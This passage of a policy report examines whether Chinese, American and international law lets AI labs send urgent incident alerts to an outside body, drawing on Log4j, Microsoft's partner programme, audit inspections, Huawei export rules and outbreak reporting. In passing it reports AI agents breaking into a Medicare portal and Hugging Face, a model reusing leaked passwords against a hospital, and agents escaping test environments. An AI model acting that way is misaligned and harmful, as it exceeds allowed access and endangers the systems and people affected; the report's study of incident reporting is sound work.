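| An alert channel in Geneva | No | 9 |
| The public | No, though the industry and public security ministries can decide to publish early | 9 |

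The lab could still advise the hospital to close remote login, as long as the message did not reveal the flaw. The rules may not apply to the original specimen, in which the model reused leaked passwords, because a leaked password is not a flaw in a product. If the flaw were in the lab's own model, Article 7 would require the lab to warn affected users and tell them how to protect themselves. That duty does not exclude users abroad, but it would not cover a hospital that had never used the model.

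According to Duan and Xie, a supplier that fails to report and then refuses to correct the failure, or causes serious consequences, can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. An organisation that breaks the limits on disclosure faces a smaller fine, but the authorities can also suspend its business or revoke its licence.

### Alibaba and the Log4j flaw

The best-known case involved a flaw in Log4j and came less than three months after the rules took effect. Log4j is free software that records what a computer system is doing, and developers had built it into thousands of other programs. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a machine by getting Log4j to record a specially written message. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j. Most of the dates below come from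 the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | The engineer emails Apache a description of the flaw and a working example of an attack |
| 29 November | Apache's developers begin reviewing a fix on a public website |
| 1 December | Earliest known use of the flaw, apparently someone testing the engineer's example |
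| 6 December | Apache marks a trial version that includes the fix |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw on WeChat, and the engineer warns Apache about the post |
| 10 December | Apache releases the fix |
| 13 December | Alibaba informs the ministry, according to the Chinese government |
| 22 December | Chinese media report that the ministry has penalised Alibaba Cloud |

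Alibaba therefore told the software's foreign maker about the flaw nineteen days before it told its own government. By the time Alibaba told the government, the ministry already knew, because someone else had reported the flaw on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. Membership amounted to official recognition of a company's skill in handling threats, so losing it could hurt business, according to *Apache Log4j bug* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The newspaper could not estimate the loss. The reported penalty did not include a fine or any action against the engineer.

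The reported reasons for the penalty do not include the email to Apache itself. The newspaper's headline says the ministry acted because Alibaba had not told the government "first", but the notice quoted by ZDNet says Alibaba failed to report "in a timely manner". A lab that had to tell the ministry first would have to delay its alert until it had filed a report, whereas a lab that only had to report promptly could send both at once. The wording of the notice and of Article 7 supports the milder reading.

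The legal basis is also uncertain. The ministry published no statement, and when the Cyber Safety Review Board asked the Chinese government about the penalty, the government replied with a statement about Log4j that did not answer the question. Scott and colleagues think the ministry may have relied on the partnership's contract instead of the 2021 rules, and an anonymous source told them this was more likely. If so, a lab outside the partnership would have nothing comparable to lose. The penalty may also not have been entirely about Log4j, because Alibaba was in wider trouble with the government at the time and had recently been fined $2.8 billion in an antitrust case.

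If Alibaba had followed the two-day rule, the ministry would have known about the flaw by 26 November, two weeks before the public fix. The Board worried about such early notice, and also that the penalty would deter other researchers from reporting flaws responsibly. It examined classified and public information and found no confirmed use of the flaw by Chinese or other state hackers before 9 December. But because Alibaba did not report to the ministry on time, this finding is weak evidence about what happens when a company does.

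### Whether Chinese researchers stopped reporting

Scott and colleagues looked for a deterrent effect in public records. Software companies usually credit the people who report flaws to them, so the researchers collected credits published by Apple, Microsoft, VMware, F5 and Red Hat and matched the credited organisations to countries. They looked for changes in July 2020, when the reporting duty appeared in a draft; July 2021, when the government published the rules; and September 2021, when the rules took effect.

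Apple's records, the largest set at 14,740 entries, showed no significant change at any of these dates, and neither did VMware's. F5's records credited no Chinese organisations. In Red Hat's records, credits to Chinese organisations dropped in 2017, too early for the rules to be the cause, and began recovering in August 2020.

In Microsoft's records, by contrast, credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. A statistical model based on earlier trends and reports from elsewhere predicted an average of about 27 a month from then on, but the actual average was about 11. Taken alone, these figures look like strong evidence that researchers began reporting less as soon as they heard about the new duty.

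Most of the fall, however, came from the security firm Qihoo 360, which earned 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and only 11 afterwards. On 5 June 2020 the US Commerce Department had put Qihoo on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign companies. Scott and colleagues think the listing explains the fall better than the Chinese draft does. Some smaller Chinese firms more than doubled their reports in the same period, and Alibaba's had dried up in early 2019.

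The Entity List does not forbid a Chinese company from sending Microsoft a flaw report. But a Microsoft engineer who replied with technical questions might release controlled technology, and a cautious legal department might well prefer to end the conversation. If Scott and colleagues are right about the cause, an American export control discouraged warnings to an American company more than China's reporting rule did.

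Qihoo may also have kept reporting for a while without credit. Microsoft's uncredited reports rose about as much as the Chinese credits fell, and stayed high for about five months. Microsoft may have been working through flaws that Qihoo had reported before the listing and leaving out its name. The study is therefore better evidence about public credit than about private warnings. It also covers less than a year after the rules took effect, and companies often publish a credit months after receiving the report.

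Later evidence is thinner. Cary and Del Rosso report that one unnamed foreign company received significantly fewer flaw reports from China while it was complying with the two-day rule. They learned this through their own work, so outsiders can't check it, and one company's experience isn't enough to show a trend.

The effect of a more explicit restriction was easier to see. In 2017 China's Ministry of Public Security stopped security researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where Chinese teams had dominated and won large prizes for demonstrating new flaws that the software's makers could then fix. The teams' success ended abruptly in 2018. One company, Beijing Chaitin, told the press that it would prioritize reporting flaws to a database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

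### Where the ministry sends the reports

A company deciding whether to report may also care what officials will do with the information. Cary and Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, tried to work out which organisations can see a flaw report after it reaches the industry ministry. They used published regulations, procurement documents, membership lists and the databases' instructions.

The 2021 rules require the ministry to share reports with the Ministry of Public Security and with China's national computer emergency team. The team runs an older flaw database and shares its contents with partner organisations, which are supposed to use them to protect customers. Cary and Del Rosso found that those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, a contractor for the Chinese military, and a university research centre that studies both attack and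 defence. A flaw that a company reports under these rules can therefore reach an intelligence agency without anyone invoking the National Intelligence Law.

The Ministry of State Security also collects flaws through its own database, which has 151 partner companies, each with an annual quota. A company in the top tier must employ at least twenty researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for all the tiers and calculated that the ministry receives at least 1,955 flaws a year. They relied on the membership requirements because the database does not credit individual companies. The figure covers submissions from a partnership that companies apply to join, not reports made under the two-day rule.

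The study shows who has access to the reports but does not trace any particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. Logging in to the industry ministry's database requires Chinese nationality and a Chinese telephone number, so the researchers could not see how quickly reports move or which partners open them. They cite Microsoft's 2022 judgement that the rules had "likely" increased Chinese hackers' use of previously unknown flaws, but acknowledge that this judgement rested on less than a year of data.

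Cary and Del Rosso also found that the emergency team's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Since the rules delay publication until a fix exists, they suspect that the industry ministry is not passing these flaws to the makers. Researchers might instead have stopped reporting them, or the makers might be slow to fix them. A foreign company that receives fewer warnings cannot easily tell which of these is happening.

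The system may also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can read the ministry's reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can start detecting attacks before a fix exists. The United States has no equivalent duty to report, but its agencies also keep some of the flaws they find for offensive use, after a review that weighs keeping a flaw secret against telling the maker.

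### Microsoft and its Chinese partners

In 2025, suspicion of the Chinese rules affected information going into China. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given selected security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so that they can prepare defences before the public hears. Some members were Chinese companies, and the two-day rule might require them to pass on what they learned.

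In July 2025 hackers attacked organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, who said Microsoft had told members about the problem on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. ProPublica reports that Microsoft dated the first Chinese attacks to 7 July or earlier. Microsoft released its first fix on 8 July, so those hackers could not have learned of the flaws by studying the fix.

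By 25 July Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the details, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025). Childs called a leak from the programme the "likeliest scenario", partly because most of the attack traffic came from China. The inference is reasonable, but the timing would look much the same if the hackers had found the flaws themselves or stolen the details from a member. Microsoft declined to name any company. Even proof that a member had leaked the details would not show that the two-day rule was responsible, because an employee could have passed them to hackers directly.

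Microsoft restricted access anyway. It confirmed on 20 August that the change had taken effect in July, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). The change applies to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to their governments, so a Chinese member loses access even if it has done nothing wrong. Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025) explains that these companies now get general written descriptions instead of code that demonstrates the attack.

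The Chinese rule thus led Microsoft to tell Chinese defenders less, although no American law required this. But Microsoft made the change almost four years after the rule took effect, and only after a major attack. It also kept sending descriptions, much as a lab might share the trigger in general terms (field 5) and withhold the details.

### American labs that were free to speak

OpenAI was under no comparable reporting rule in June 2026, when one of its agents entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The government heard about it about three months later. American export controls don't explain the delay well, because the controls on hacking tools do not cover telling a network's owner about a possible break-in.

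Fear of other laws is a more plausible explanation. Entering a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, so a company that tells a government its software has done this gives evidence against itself. Also in June, a letter that Washington sent to Anthropic after another company's warning led to the shutdown of two models. A company's lawyers may well have been nervous, though the timing is not evidence that they were.

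OpenAI also had a commercial reason to delay, since customers may hesitate to give an agent access to their systems if it has broken into a government's. But if OpenAI's staff did not notice the break-in for weeks, much of the delay was a failure of monitoring rather than a choice to stay silent. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right, but a legal ban on warning Australia is the least likely.

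In July, weeks after the Medicare breach, OpenAI did publish an account of its models' break-in at Hugging Face. It may have had a commercial reason to go public, since Hugging Face's engineers might have discovered the intrusion and announced it themselves. In 2025, Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of the espionage campaign that used its coding agent. That account was less awkward for the company because outsiders had misused the product. Investigations take time, and publishing too early can warn the attackers.

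The EU has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped test environments. The EU AI Act requires firms to report serious incidents, but it exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. A lab whose unreleased model escaped during a test could therefore argue that it did not have to report the escape. Once the regulator asks, the lab has to weigh replying against a possible fine, so its answers are poor evidence of whether it would have warned anyone unprompted.

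### How little people share without a ban

Outsiders who find problems in AI systems offer another comparison, because they usually have no secrets of their own to protect. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI flaw reports do not normally pass them on to other organisations. Some flaws, such as a wording that gets around the safeguards of several chatbots, affect many companies' models. Whoever finds one has to report it to each developer separately, on a different form each time.

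Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, and only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google covered only each company's own products. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and several asked Longpre's team where to send a flaw that affected more than one developer. Others posted the flaws they found on social media. OpenAI had more than one form that could cover the same problem. Google defined four kinds of attack through prompts but accepted only three in its reward programme for security flaws.

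The main obstacles to reporting are practical, such as obscure forms, incompatible categories and uncertainty about what happens after a report, rather than laws against disclosure. One important exception is a flaw that makes a model produce sexual images of children, because possessing or sending the evidence can itself be a crime, whatever the reporter's motive. In those cases the law may well be why a researcher stays silent. Only one of the twelve systems gave guidance on handling such material.

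The researchers' proposed common form, FLARE-AI, would remove some of the practical obstacles, because a person could send one report to several developers and incident databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, which suggests they are somewhat willing to receive reports in a common format. But sending reports remains optional, and the tool does not require a developer to tell competitors about a flaw in its own model.

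People in the field regard this as a serious gap. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of making AI more secure. Better systems for sharing information and incident reports ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, but those companies have no obvious way to make money from trusted reporting channels.

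### How much of the silence is legal

Evidence from software flaws probably overstates how willing companies would be to report an AI incident. Alibaba's engineer was reporting a mistake in someone else's code, and people who find such flaws can earn public credit and often money. One platform that pays finders on behalf of American companies sent $4.2 million to researchers in China in 2021, a tenth of its total. A lab that reports a break-in by its own model gets no reward and may have to explain why its containment failed, so even with no legal risk it has less reason to report than Alibaba had.

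The comparison with software flaws is too pessimistic in another respect. A report of an unknown flaw can tell attackers something they did not know, which is why governments compete for such reports. Scott and colleagues point out that incident reports carry less of this risk, because the intrusion has already happened. Officials in Beijing or Washington should therefore have less reason to delay the specimen's first and last fields than a description of a new flaw in Log4j.

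The law seems to best explain which recipients a company avoids. Chinese researchers stayed away from foreign contests after a ban, and Microsoft cut back what it sent to companies that had to report to their governments. Qihoo's reports are probably another example, though the cause is less certain. There is no convincing evidence that the vaguer parts of China's 2021 rules stopped researchers from warning foreign makers. But the rules allow those warnings, while their limit on foreign recipients covers an alert channel, so this finding gives little reason to expect that firms would report to one.

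American labs give a rough idea of how much silence would remain without such a limit. They can lawfully send the most urgent parts of an alert to almost anyone, yet Australia still waited about three months. This delay shows that labs need more than permission to report promptly, though one case isn't enough to calculate what share of the silence would remain. If Beijing exempted AI alerts, a lab in Hangzhou would have one less reason to keep quiet about a hospital in Brazil, but it would still have all the reasons that a lab in San Francisco has.

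## Will rival governments permit disclosure to an outside body?

Beijing could make such an exemption without amending a statute, because Article 36 of the Data Security Law and the data-export rules require approval rather than ban disclosure. American officials can likewise grant permission through export licences. On this view, the legal problem is largely administrative. Officials could approve AI alerts as a class in advance, so that engineers would not have to seek approval in the middle of the night.

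Such a permission would be a general authorisation, in which a home state publishes a statement that its firms may send a defined kind of message to named recipients without asking each time. Neither China nor the United States appears to have issued one for AI alerts. The idea is legally quite ordinary, since both already use similar instruments for other purposes, such as American licence exceptions and China's 2024 exemptions for routine data exports.

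An authorisation would satisfy Article 36 and the export rules, but a lab could still face compelled access and foreign lawsuits. It is harder to establish whether governments that distrust each other grant such permissions, how long they take to do so and whether the permissions last. Disputes over company audits, technical standards and disease outbreaks provide some evidence, although only the outbreaks involved warnings as urgent as the specimen alert.

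### The audit papers of Chinese companies

A company that sells shares in the United States must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect those auditors, including foreign ones. Its inspectors read the audit papers, which record what the auditor tested and what evidence it found. A Chinese company's audit papers might include contracts with ministries or data about customers.

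The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) explains that in 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission limited American inspectors' access to audit papers, citing national security. According to the National Law Review, accounting firms were reluctant to give documents to foreign regulators because they risked prosecution under China's State Secrets Law. American law required them to produce the same documents. In 2015 the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks each paid $500,000 to settle an American case over papers they had withheld.

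The two sides had by then signed a memorandum, announced in May 2013, that let each country's regulators ask the other's for audit documents needed in an investigation (PCAOB, 2013). But the Chinese commission could refuse if it judged, case by case, that the papers contained "sensitive information" (Mondaq, *Implementation of the MOU Entered into Between US PCAOB and Chinese Regulators*). The PCAOB later added a note to its announcement saying that China had not cooperated enough for it to get documents and testimony in time. A trial inspection in 2016 ended in deadlock. China then offered to let the Americans choose any state-owned company for a joint trial, but the PCAOB's chairman, William Duhnke, called China's proposals "materially deficient", Compliance Week reported.

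China had allowed disclosure for nine years, with little result. An authorisation for AI firms with the same exception would probably work no better, because an official could declare the logs sensitive after the model had escaped.

Pressure to let US inspectors examine Chinese auditors increased in 2020. In April the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, whose shares traded in New York, disclosed that employees had fabricated sales. In December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would ban trading in a company's shares if inspectors could not examine its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two. A year after the act passed, PCAOB (2021) formally found that Chinese authorities were blocking its inspections. The auditors concerned had signed reports for 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion.

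Chinese regulators began to cooperate before any new agreement was in place. The PCAOB opened investigations in March 2022, and in April the Chinese commission started helping with the PCAOB's document requests. That month it also proposed dropping a rule requiring Chinese officials to lead on-site inspections. On 12 August PetroChina, China Life and three other big state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which reduced the amount of sensitive material that future inspections could expose. The two governments' regulators signed a protocol on 26 August, twenty months after the delisting law.

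The United States and China have not published the text of their audit inspection agreement, reportedly at China's request, and they describe it differently. According to the American account, inspectors choose which audits to examine, see complete audit papers and interview whomever they want. According to the Chinese account, which emphasises consultation about inspection plans, Chinese authorities obtain and transfer the documents, take part in the interviews and apply China's data laws. The Congressional Research Service warned that these arrangements could let China slow inspections or restrict what inspectors see.

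The first inspections went better than that warning suggested. The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to examine eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2022). They deliberately chose from the types of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. Chinese authorities did not withhold or black out anything, and they met both deadlines for transferring documents. In December the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was blocking access.

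PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, so the accounts may still be correct. The PCAOB said such high rates were not unexpected in a first inspection. Eight audits are also too few to judge an industry; KPMG Huazhen was the main auditor of 30 American-listed clients and worked on 77 other audits, according to its PCAOB inspection report. The results are still encouraging about whether governments will permit disclosure, because inspectors would probably have found less if Chinese officials had chosen what they saw, and because China did not end the arrangement when the PCAOB published the findings.

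The access has lasted, though some American officials doubt its quality. In a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, a PCAOB board member said that inspections were in their fourth year and had produced critical findings at every Chinese and Hong Kong firm examined. The PCAOB had also brought and settled disciplinary cases. But most of the roughly 70 mainland companies that had joined American exchanges that year used auditors outside China. The board planned to look closely at these auditors, which the access to firms in China does not cover.

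Senator Rick Scott's office published a letter objecting that the protocol lets Beijing control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information. In February 2026, Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that a newly appointed board would investigate suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). Atkins called Chinese auditors "one of the main issues" for the board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026).

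Eight months later, the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the securities commission and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes the trip as the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB. The Shanghai location matters because China had said in 2022 that the inspectors must work from Hong Kong.

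The PCAOB protocol weakens the claim that Article 36 makes disclosure to foreign enforcers impossible. The PCAOB investigates and punishes firms, and Beijing agreed to the protocol almost a year after the Data Security Law took effect. Zhou and colleagues had thought that even routine filings with American securities regulators would need approval, but Beijing approved something much more intrusive and has kept approving it. However, under the protocol, Chinese regulators pass documents to foreign inspectors over a period of weeks, which is very different from letting a firm contact whomever it likes at any hour.

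### Huawei and the American exemptions

In the Huawei dispute, American law restricted disclosure, and American organisations wanted it relaxed. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, companies needed a licence to give it any technology subject to the Export Administration Regulations, even EAR99 technology, which can normally go almost anywhere without one. They could still share published information without a licence.

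Four days after the listing took effect, Commerce issued a temporary general licence. It allowed companies to keep existing networks and phones running, to tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment and, at first, to work with it on standards for 5G mobile networks. The government had a strong reason to hurry, since rural American telephone companies used Huawei equipment. In August 2020 it replaced the temporary licence with a lasting but narrower permission for security research on networks already in operation.

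Organisations outside government were still unsure what the rules allowed. In May 2019 the IEEE, an American-based association of engineers, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that the restrictions allowed such work. That September the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended Huawei because of the export rules.

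FIRST is probably the existing organisation most like an AI alert channel. Its members are computer security response teams from companies, governments and universities, and they exchange information about threats in private. No government controls it, but it is incorporated in the United States and has to follow American law. The exemption for published information did not cover its confidential exchanges. The temporary licence covered flaws in Huawei's own products, but not the attacks on other companies' products that FIRST's members also discuss.

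Many of those exchanges would probably have been lawful anyway. A list of the addresses an attack is coming from, for example, contains no instructions for building a controlled item. But FIRST could hardly have checked every message hundreds of teams might send, and excluding one member was much easier. An alert channel in New York could face the same choice if Commerce listed one of its Chinese members.

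Standards bodies had a similar problem. In bodies such as 3GPP, engineers from competing companies explain technical proposals to each other and agree on common specifications. American engineers worried that answering a Huawei engineer's question might release controlled technology. Commerce removed the clause on 5G standards from the temporary licence in August 2019, and its general guidance did not resolve the uncertainty. Some companies told their engineers to say little or stay away, while Huawei's engineers continued to take part in the discussions. The restriction therefore weakened American influence over the standards, and in April 2020 a group of Republican senators asked the administration to fix it.

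Commerce issued an exemption in June 2020 and has revised it twice.

| Rule | What it changed |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Companies could share lightly controlled technology with Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence, to help write or revise a standard in a voluntary body with open and balanced procedures |
| September 2022 | The exemption covered everyone on the Entity List, some software and certain encryption technology. The body's procedures mattered less, but participants had to intend to publish the standard |
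| July 2024 | Commerce revised the rules again after public comments, so that worries about compliance would not keep American firms out of legitimate standards work |

The first of these came thirteen months after the listing, and the last came more than five years after it. "Lightly controlled" means EAR99 technology or technology controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, so the exemption does not let a company explain how to make a restricted chip. The exemption also does not cover ordinary business with a listed company.

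These rules would help people design an alert channel more than use it. An American engineer could work with a listed Chinese company in a standards body to agree on a common alert form, but the rules would not cover an actual alert, because it is not a contribution to a standard. The incident-response exclusion that followed the Wassenaar amendment does not solve this either. It mostly turns controlled technology into EAR99 technology, which companies still need a licence to send to a listed company. In January 2025 Commerce listed Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, and while that listing stands, an American lab should be careful about sending it more than the incident and the protective steps.

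### Outbreaks and the first coronavirus genome

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states and contain the most developed rules for sending urgent warnings to an outside body. Governments rewrote them in 2005, two years after China concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak. A state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO), through a designated national office, within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency. The regulations give hospitals and laboratories no reporting role of their own.

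The regulations partly make up for this in Article 9, which lets the WHO consider reports from unofficial sources, such as doctors or the press. The WHO must then try to verify them with the state concerned, and Article 10 gives that state 24 hours to send at least a first reply. If the state refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other states, so a government can delay a warning but may not be able to stop it.

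On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website and from ProMED, an online service that collects outbreak reports. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the regulations require but far quicker than anything in the audit dispute.

Other countries also needed the virus's genome to design tests. On 3 January China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the outbreak without permission, and to destroy their samples or hand them over. The same day, a team led by Zhang Yongzhen at the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center received a sample. By 5 January the team had sequenced the genome and warned health officials. The Associated Press later reported that government laboratories had sequenced the virus too. China had still not released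 a genome by 11 January, when Edward Holmes, a colleague of Zhang's in Sydney, telephoned him. Zhang agreed to publish the sequence, and Holmes put it online within about an hour.

Official sequences followed that weekend. By 13 January the American company Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine. But authorities in Shanghai closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" on 12 January. The South China Morning Post reported in February that the laboratory had received no explanation and had asked several times to reopen.

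Nobody has shown that the closure was a punishment. Chinese officials have defended the order of 3 January as a biosafety measure and say China shared information promptly. But closing a laboratory the day after an unauthorised publication sets a discouraging example for other scientists, whatever the reason. In 2024 Zhang camped outside his laboratory after the centre evicted his team. The centre said it needed to renovate the building, and the dispute may have been unrelated to the genome.

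A Chinese scientist had tried to publish the genome even earlier. Documents released by a US congressional committee in 2024 show that Ren Lili, a virologist in Beijing, submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, an American public database, on 28 December 2019. GenBank's staff, who had no way of knowing what it was, asked for missing technical details, received no answer and removed the submission from their queue in mid-January. Publishing it promptly would have given the world the genome two weeks sooner. An alert channel that rejects incomplete messages could delay a warning in the same way.

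Amendments to the health regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. They add a higher alert level, called a "pandemic emergency", and require each state to have an authority to coordinate how it applies the regulations. A new committee of member states will encourage compliance but cannot impose penalties. Governments remain responsible for notification, so a laboratory in Zhang's position would still need its government's permission. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

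### Who had leverage, and how quickly permission came

| Case | Pressure on the government | Time to a workable permission | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese audit papers | Chinese companies could lose access to American stock markets | Nine years from the first memorandum, twenty months from the delisting law | Inspections continue and now take place on the mainland, under renewed American scrutiny |
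| Flaws in Huawei equipment | American networks already depended on it | Four days | Commerce later made a narrower version permanent |
| Technical standards | American companies were losing influence to Huawei | Thirteen months | Commerce widened the exemption in 2022 and revised it in 2024 |
| Disease outbreaks | SARS had spread to other countries | Two years to agree on new rules | China replied to the WHO in two days in 2020, but restricted its laboratories |

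Foreign pressure worked in the audit case because American regulators controlled access to American stock exchanges, which Chinese companies wanted. The PCAOB credits the delisting law, and the dates support this, although the PCAOB had an interest in praising the law that gave it leverage. No AI safety body has comparable leverage. Such a body could refuse to send warnings to companies from countries without an authorisation, but that would leave those countries' hospitals exposed too. A less harmful option would be to send everyone the protective steps and reserve later technical discussions for companies whose governments let them take part fully.

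The standards exemption is a more hopeful example for AI. American companies told their own government that its rule was hurting them, so China did not have to threaten anyone. Chinese labs might make a similar complaint to their government if they were excluded from discussions of a failure that could also happen to their models, and American labs could make the same argument in Washington. Either government could then issue an authorisation for its own reasons, without waiting for a treaty.

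In every case, governments gave workable permission only after something had gone wrong. The health regulations followed SARS, the delisting law followed Luckin, and the Huawei exemptions repaired damage from the listing itself. The same may happen with AI. OpenAI's break-ins in the summer of 2026 were serious enough to alarm governments, but the US–China incident channel agreed that September connects officials and does not authorise companies to report. Governments might not grant broader permission until an incident harms many people, and officials drafting it during the incident might write it too narrowly, as Commerce apparently did for FIRST's purposes in May 2019.

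No government in these cases reviewed and approved a specific disclosure to a rival or an outside body within hours. The quickest decision, the temporary licence for Huawei, took four days. Zhang approved publication during a single telephone call, but he had no official permission. In the closest AI example, Woodward and Rogoyski say that two weeks passed between the June 2026 letter to Anthropic and the exemption for its trusted partners. American export rules let a company request emergency processing of a licence but do not guarantee an answer within a set number of hours.

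Information moved quickly when permission already existed. An American engineer who knows that the standards exemption applies can answer a Huawei colleague's question immediately. Chinese regulators met the PCAOB's deadlines for documents once the protocol was in place. A permanent approval desk for AI alerts would be useful for detailed logs, but relying on one for the first message would be risky.

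### Minimum terms for an AI authorisation

A general authorisation could therefore cover only the parts of the specimen that a hospital needs first and leave the rest to a slower procedure. The terms below are a sketch based on the laws and the three cases, and no government has proposed them.

| Term | Minimum content | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The incident, the source, a general account of the behaviour and the protective steps, including addresses to block | The 2013 memorandum let officials decide what was sensitive case by case |
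| Recipients | The alert channel, the victims and named national authorities, with permission for the channel to forward the message | Article 36 may apply once a foreign regulator receives it |
| Notice to the home state | A copy at the same time, with no need to wait for a reply | No government in these cases approved a disclosure within hours |
| Protection | No penalty for a firm or employee who follows the terms in good faith, even if officials later classify the information | Chinese regulators may designate data as important afterwards |
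| Further details | A named office that answers requests to send logs or internal causes within 24 hours | Chinese law does not say clearly who approves disclosures under Article 36 |
| Withdrawal | Public notice, with no effect on alerts already sent | Firms will not rely on a permission that can disappear without warning |
| Text | One published text, with official versions in each language | The two sides describe the audit protocol differently |

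Each government would need a different legal instrument. In China, the Cyberspace Administration could exempt the message from the data-export procedures, much as it exempted routine transfers in 2024. It probably could not authorise disclosure under Article 36 on its own, so the State Council might have to name the competent authority and approve the recipients. Firms still lack a clear procedure for applying under that article, and an authorisation would at least resolve that problem for one type of message.

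Washington could permit disclosure through a licence exception. This would matter most for messages to companies on the Entity List, since American law already allows a lab to send most of the specimen elsewhere. The exception would have to mention that list expressly, and Commerce would have to promise not to override it with an is-informed letter except on stated grounds. A French lab would need less, perhaps an advance opinion that the approved fields do not threaten France's essential interests.

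Governments would find it harder to agree on who should receive a warning than on its content. Beijing might accept a technical body but object to the European Commission, which can fine Chinese companies. Excluding regulators would make the authorisation easier to sign, but smaller hospitals might never receive a warning that the channel could not forward to a regulator. One compromise would let regulators use the warning to protect people but not as evidence against the sender. The EU would have to change its law or practice to make that promise reliable, and the regulator could still investigate using evidence it found elsewhere.

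An authorisation could also discourage American labs from making disclosures that are already lawful. They do not currently need permission to tell a hospital in Brazil to close remote login, for example. If Washington published a list of approved fields, a cautious lawyer might read it as a complete list of what the lab could send. The authorisation should therefore state that disclosures that were already lawful still need no permission. A Chinese version should include the same statement, although labs there have fewer clear freedoms to preserve.

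Either government could withdraw its permission in the middle of a crisis. The United States can suspend even ordinary licence exceptions without notice. Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to AI models with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, but Europe, Russia and China paid for their own systems because it could still deny them the service. If permission to report could be revoked, firms might similarly keep private contacts with engineers abroad and use the official channel only when they had to. A notice period would reduce this problem, but neither government is likely to give up its power to suspend permission in a war.

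Both governments could test the arrangement before an incident. The PCAOB tested the 2022 protocol by requesting two transfers of documents, rather than accepting the protocol itself as proof of access. Similarly, a lab in Hangzhou and another in San Francisco could each send a harmless practice alert at night to the same recipients, with a copy to their own governments. If the Hangzhou lab's lawyers still insisted on phoning an official first, the authorisation would need rewriting.

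## Can an international body keep reports confidential from states?

Even if both governments let their labs send alerts, the channel that receives them needs an office, funding and staff, and each of these gives some government a way to get at the reports. States have dealt with this problem before by giving many of the organisations they share legal immunities, so that no member can easily search or sue them.

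### Archives, courts and staff

The standard protections for UN agencies such as the WHO come from a 1947 convention, reproduced in the Union of International Associations' *International Associations Statutes Series*. An agency is immune from every form of legal process unless it agrees otherwise, so a court cannot make it produce documents. Its premises and archives are inviolable, so officials may not enter the building or seize the files without its consent. The United States never joined this convention, but both it and China belong to a similar one from 1946 that protects the UN itself.

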